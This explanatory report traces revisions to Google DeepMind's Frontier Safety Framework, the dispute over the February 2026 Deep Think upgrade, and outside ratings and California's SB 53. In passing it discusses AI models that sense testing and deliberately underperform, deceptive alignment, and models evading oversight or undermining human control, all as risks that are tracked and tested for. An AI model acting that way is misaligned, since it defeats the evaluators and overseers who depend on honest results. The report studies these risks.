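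Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on outside testing for each of the three misuse risks it covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google also assessed how hard its safeguards are to get around and whether people could lose control of the model. It found that the model was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process. In the section on weapons, Google examined whether the model could tell it was being tested and deliberately underperform, which would make its other test results less reliable.

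## Revisions of the Frontier Safety Framework and the Deep Think dispute

Google tests models such as Gemini 4 Argon under its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). The basic method has stayed the same, but Google has changed which risks the framework covers, when Google must test and what it must do before a release. Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, and the Midas Project accuses it of evading the rule on when an updated model needs a new risk assessment.

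### How the framework works

Google sets Critical Capability Levels by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

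Google then runs early warning evaluations, tests built around specific threats. It tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, so that the results reflect what a determined user could get the model to do.

When a model crosses the alert threshold below a Critical Capability Level, Google judges how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan. Most plans combine security and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse and blocking accounts. Security matters because anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the other safeguards.

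Google's last step is to decide whether to release the model. If the model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches a Critical Capability Level, staff must write a safety case arguing that the mitigations have reduced the risk enough, and an internal body must accept it before Google releases the model outside the company. Models that could greatly accelerate AI research also need this approval for high-risk uses inside Google. Google may consult outside experts or governments, but the framework does not require it to.

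### What Google changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It described several levels of security and deployment safeguards, but the company had not yet decided which ones each dangerous capability would require.

| Version | Change from the previous version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Widens biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Stronger |
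| 2.0 | Adds an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, which mostly replaces the autonomy domain | Stronger |
| 2.0 | Recommends a security level for each misuse threshold | Stronger |
| 2.0 | Requires a safety case for every misuse threshold before general release | Stronger |
| 2.0 | Replaces specific testing intervals with "regularly" | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation | Stronger |
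| 3.0 | Ties risk assessments to releases and material improvements | Stronger |
| 3.0 | Extends safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research | Stronger |
| 3.0 | Removes numbers from the thresholds | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Removes the explicit option of pausing development | Weaker |
| 3.1 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels | Stronger |
| 3.1 | Raises the recommended security for misuse thresholds | Stronger |
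| 3.1 | Merges misalignment with AI research | Neutral |
| 3.1 | Adds a second condition for reassessing an updated model | Weaker |

The rule on testing frequency has changed the most. In 2024 Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), Google DeepMind said only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that showed an exceptional jump in ability. Version 3.0 (September 2025) requires an assessment before a new model's first external release and another when a later version improves materially. This is arguably better than a fixed interval, because the model is tested before the public gets it. In its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro,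 Google DeepMind said it also still tests at "a fixed cadence", but did not give the interval.

Version 3.0 removed numbers from two thresholds, making it harder for an outsider to show that a model had met them. In version 2.0, one cyber threshold was a tenfold cut in the cost of serious attacks, and the first AI research threshold included a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance. The new definitions focus more directly on severe harm.

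Google has also softened its language about pausing. In 2024 it said that if safeguards were not ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0 a response plan "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 does not mention one. Google still cannot release a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level until the internal body approves it, so the practical loss is smaller than it looks. Further development still depends on security that Google itself judges adequate.

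Google bases its security recommendations on a scale from the research institute RAND, on which higher levels should withstand more capable attackers. Since version 2.0, it has recommended level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it. For misuse thresholds, it recommended level 2 until version 3.1, when it raised the recommendation to "2+", its own label for level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks and round-the-clock searches for intruders.

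Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers smaller-scale harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. Google had previously listed the second as an exploratory Critical Capability Level, in a section that version 3.0 called "illustrative only". Although the new tier is lower, Google must now periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches the level, including its high-risk uses inside the company. Google dropped another exploratory level, for models that could undermine control even while someone monitors their reasoning.

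*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard. It objects that Google does not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm and that the new governance section does not specify who can block a release. Version 2.0 was more informative on governance because it named three internal councils that might approve response plans.

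### The sentence about other companies

In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The 2024 version had no such sentence. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justifies the addition on the grounds that security is a collective-action problem, and one company's precautions do much less good if its competitors leave equally capable models unprotected.

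Johnston was grading the frameworks for the Seoul Tracker that same month. He asked sarcastically whether he had missed a clause in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises when others did worse. He could accept a non-binding statement of intent, but he wanted Google to label it as one. His criticism was fair, because Google was presenting the policy as a fulfilled commitment while reserving the right not to adopt it.

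Google removed the sentence in version 3.0, about seven and a half months after introducing it. It kept a milder statement that its mitigations will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations take similar measures. This statement concerns how well the mitigations work and does not excuse Google from applying them.

However, the same version added more specific conditions about Google's competitors, which remain in 3.1. When Google judges whether a model with dangerous abilities is safe to release, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Google can also count its security as adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Version 2.0 had allowed Google to relax security when comparable models were widely available, as long as those models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe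 risks", a condition Google later dropped.

These conditions make some sense, because holding back Google's model protects few people if criminals can already get the same help from an unguarded one. But a company that reasons this way lets its least careful competitor set the standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards. Google's new conditions still improve on the old sentence, which could have excused it from the whole framework. They apply only to particular decisions, and Google would need to point to an actual model that was less well protected.

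### The Deep Think upgrade

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think to Ultra subscribers and some researchers and businesses. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google published no new risk evaluation with it. Google DeepMind had published a separate safety document for the previous generation, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* covered the accompanying warnings.

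The Midas Project's complaint, as Gallagher describes it, relies on version 3.0 of the framework, then in force, in which Google promised a further risk assessment whenever a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google first replied that its existing evaluations covered the upgrade because, according to a spokesperson, Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro. It mentioned its additional safety evaluations only when the group followed up.

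thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, describes Google's eventual position in similar terms: it did not think the upgrade triggered the framework's requirements, but it had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly. The blog called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics were missing the point. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build a system around an existing model and get comparable results, so developers should account for this when they first test the model. If Deep Think had only been Gemini 3 Pro with more time to think, its release might not have changed the risk much. thezvi answered that Google should in that case have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that kind of system from the start, and that if Google's system was better than what the public could build, it needed its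 own tests.

A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on "an entirely new model", and that users had apparently had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the model's predecessor.

Google's pages support most of this. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as "the upgraded core intelligence" that made the previous week's Deep Think results possible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists the 84.6% score under that name and describes the mode as built on 3.1 Pro. The spokesperson's first answer was therefore misleading at best.

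Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably an improved version of Gemini 3 Pro and not a model trained from scratch, so "entirely new" goes too far. Google DeepMind writes in the model card that 3.1 Pro "is based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture and training data.

This correction does not help Google much. Version 3.0 of the framework required an assessment before a new model's first release, and another for an improved version if the improvement was material. Google advertised 3.1 Pro as having more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro. A parenthesis in the same section allows Google to skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", and this is its best defence. But Google could hardly have known that the November assessment was still appropriate without testing the upgraded model.

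Google did test it at some point. The 3.1 Pro card describes a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", and the results are fairly reassuring:

- In cybersecurity the model crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but did not reach the Critical Capability Level. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its computing costs.
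- On a set of AI research tasks it averaged 1.27 on a scale normalised to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. That was still below the alert threshold.
- It passed three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no other model had done consistently, but its results on other tests were too uneven to trigger an alert.

thezvi was glad to have these results but objected to getting only brief summaries for a model this capable.

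The card does not give the test dates. If Google finished the full evaluation before 12 February, it followed its framework and published the results a week late. If it did not, and the additional evaluations it mentioned were much narrower, it probably broke its own rule. Version 3.0 does not require Google to publish its risk assessments, so the missing document was not in itself a breach. The Midas Project has good evidence that Google gave an unreliable account of what it had released, but it has not shown that Google skipped the assessment.

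### The reassessment rule in version 3.1

Two months later, Google changed the rule at the centre of the dispute. Under version 3.1, an updated model needs a new critical capability assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

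In version 3.0, Google DeepMind used similar words to explain that it would reassess any materially improved model because the justification might be undermined. Version 3.1 made this a separate test. Google can now accept that a model is much better than the last one and still decide that it doesn't need a full assessment, which is close to the position it took on Deep Think.

Version 3.0 already let Google rely on earlier assessments that were still appropriate, so the change is smaller than it would otherwise have been. Google also now describes a screening step in which it checks various versions of a model after each round of post-training and may run shortened safety tests. This could catch some dangerous improvements that a high benchmark score would not reveal.

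There is no public evidence that the Deep Think dispute caused the rewording. The GovAI reviewer thinks the new structure makes it easier to see how Google meets its regulatory obligations, so compliance work is another plausible explanation. Google does not mention the second condition in its change log, unless "more detail on our risk management process" is meant to cover it. Flynn and colleagues do not mention it either in their post, which Google updated for version 3.1.

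### Outside assessments and California's law

Stelling and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison of such frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 51%. The standard is demanding, and the scores measure companies' written commitments, not whether they keep them. The study predates version 3.1.

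The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a D+ for its safety framework in summer 2025, when version 2.0 was in force, a C+ in December 2025 and a C in summer 2026. The institute's index covers much more of a company's conduct than its framework, and has used 33 indicators by Stelling and colleagues' count. The slight drop after version 3.1 is weak evidence that the framework got worse, because the institute may have raised its standards. In 2026 the institute criticized the frameworks of Google and its main competitors for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

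Google DeepMind's own safety researchers are much more positive. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the company "substantially strengthened" the framework, above all in version 2.0, which clarified the expected safeguards and made Google the first company to include a section on misalignment. They also say the framework led Google to start work on mitigations well before it needed them. One example is probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity and require changes to many parts of Google's systems. Shah helped write version 2.0, so he is partly judging his own work, but he and Farquhar can see effects inside the company that outsiders cannot.

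The two views are compatible, because Google's framework could have led its staff to prepare earlier while still giving the Midas Project little to check. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes that second weakness more important, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with the law, but Google apparently has not, so the Frontier Safety Framework itself may have legal force. Gallagher considers the fine too small to deter companies of this size and points out that the law does not stop them from weakening their frameworks. She also reports Dean Ball's view that the law's flexibility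 is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and the reassessment rule in version 3.1 would be especially hard to enforce, because a regulator might have to show what Google believed about a model's risks when it decided not to retest it.
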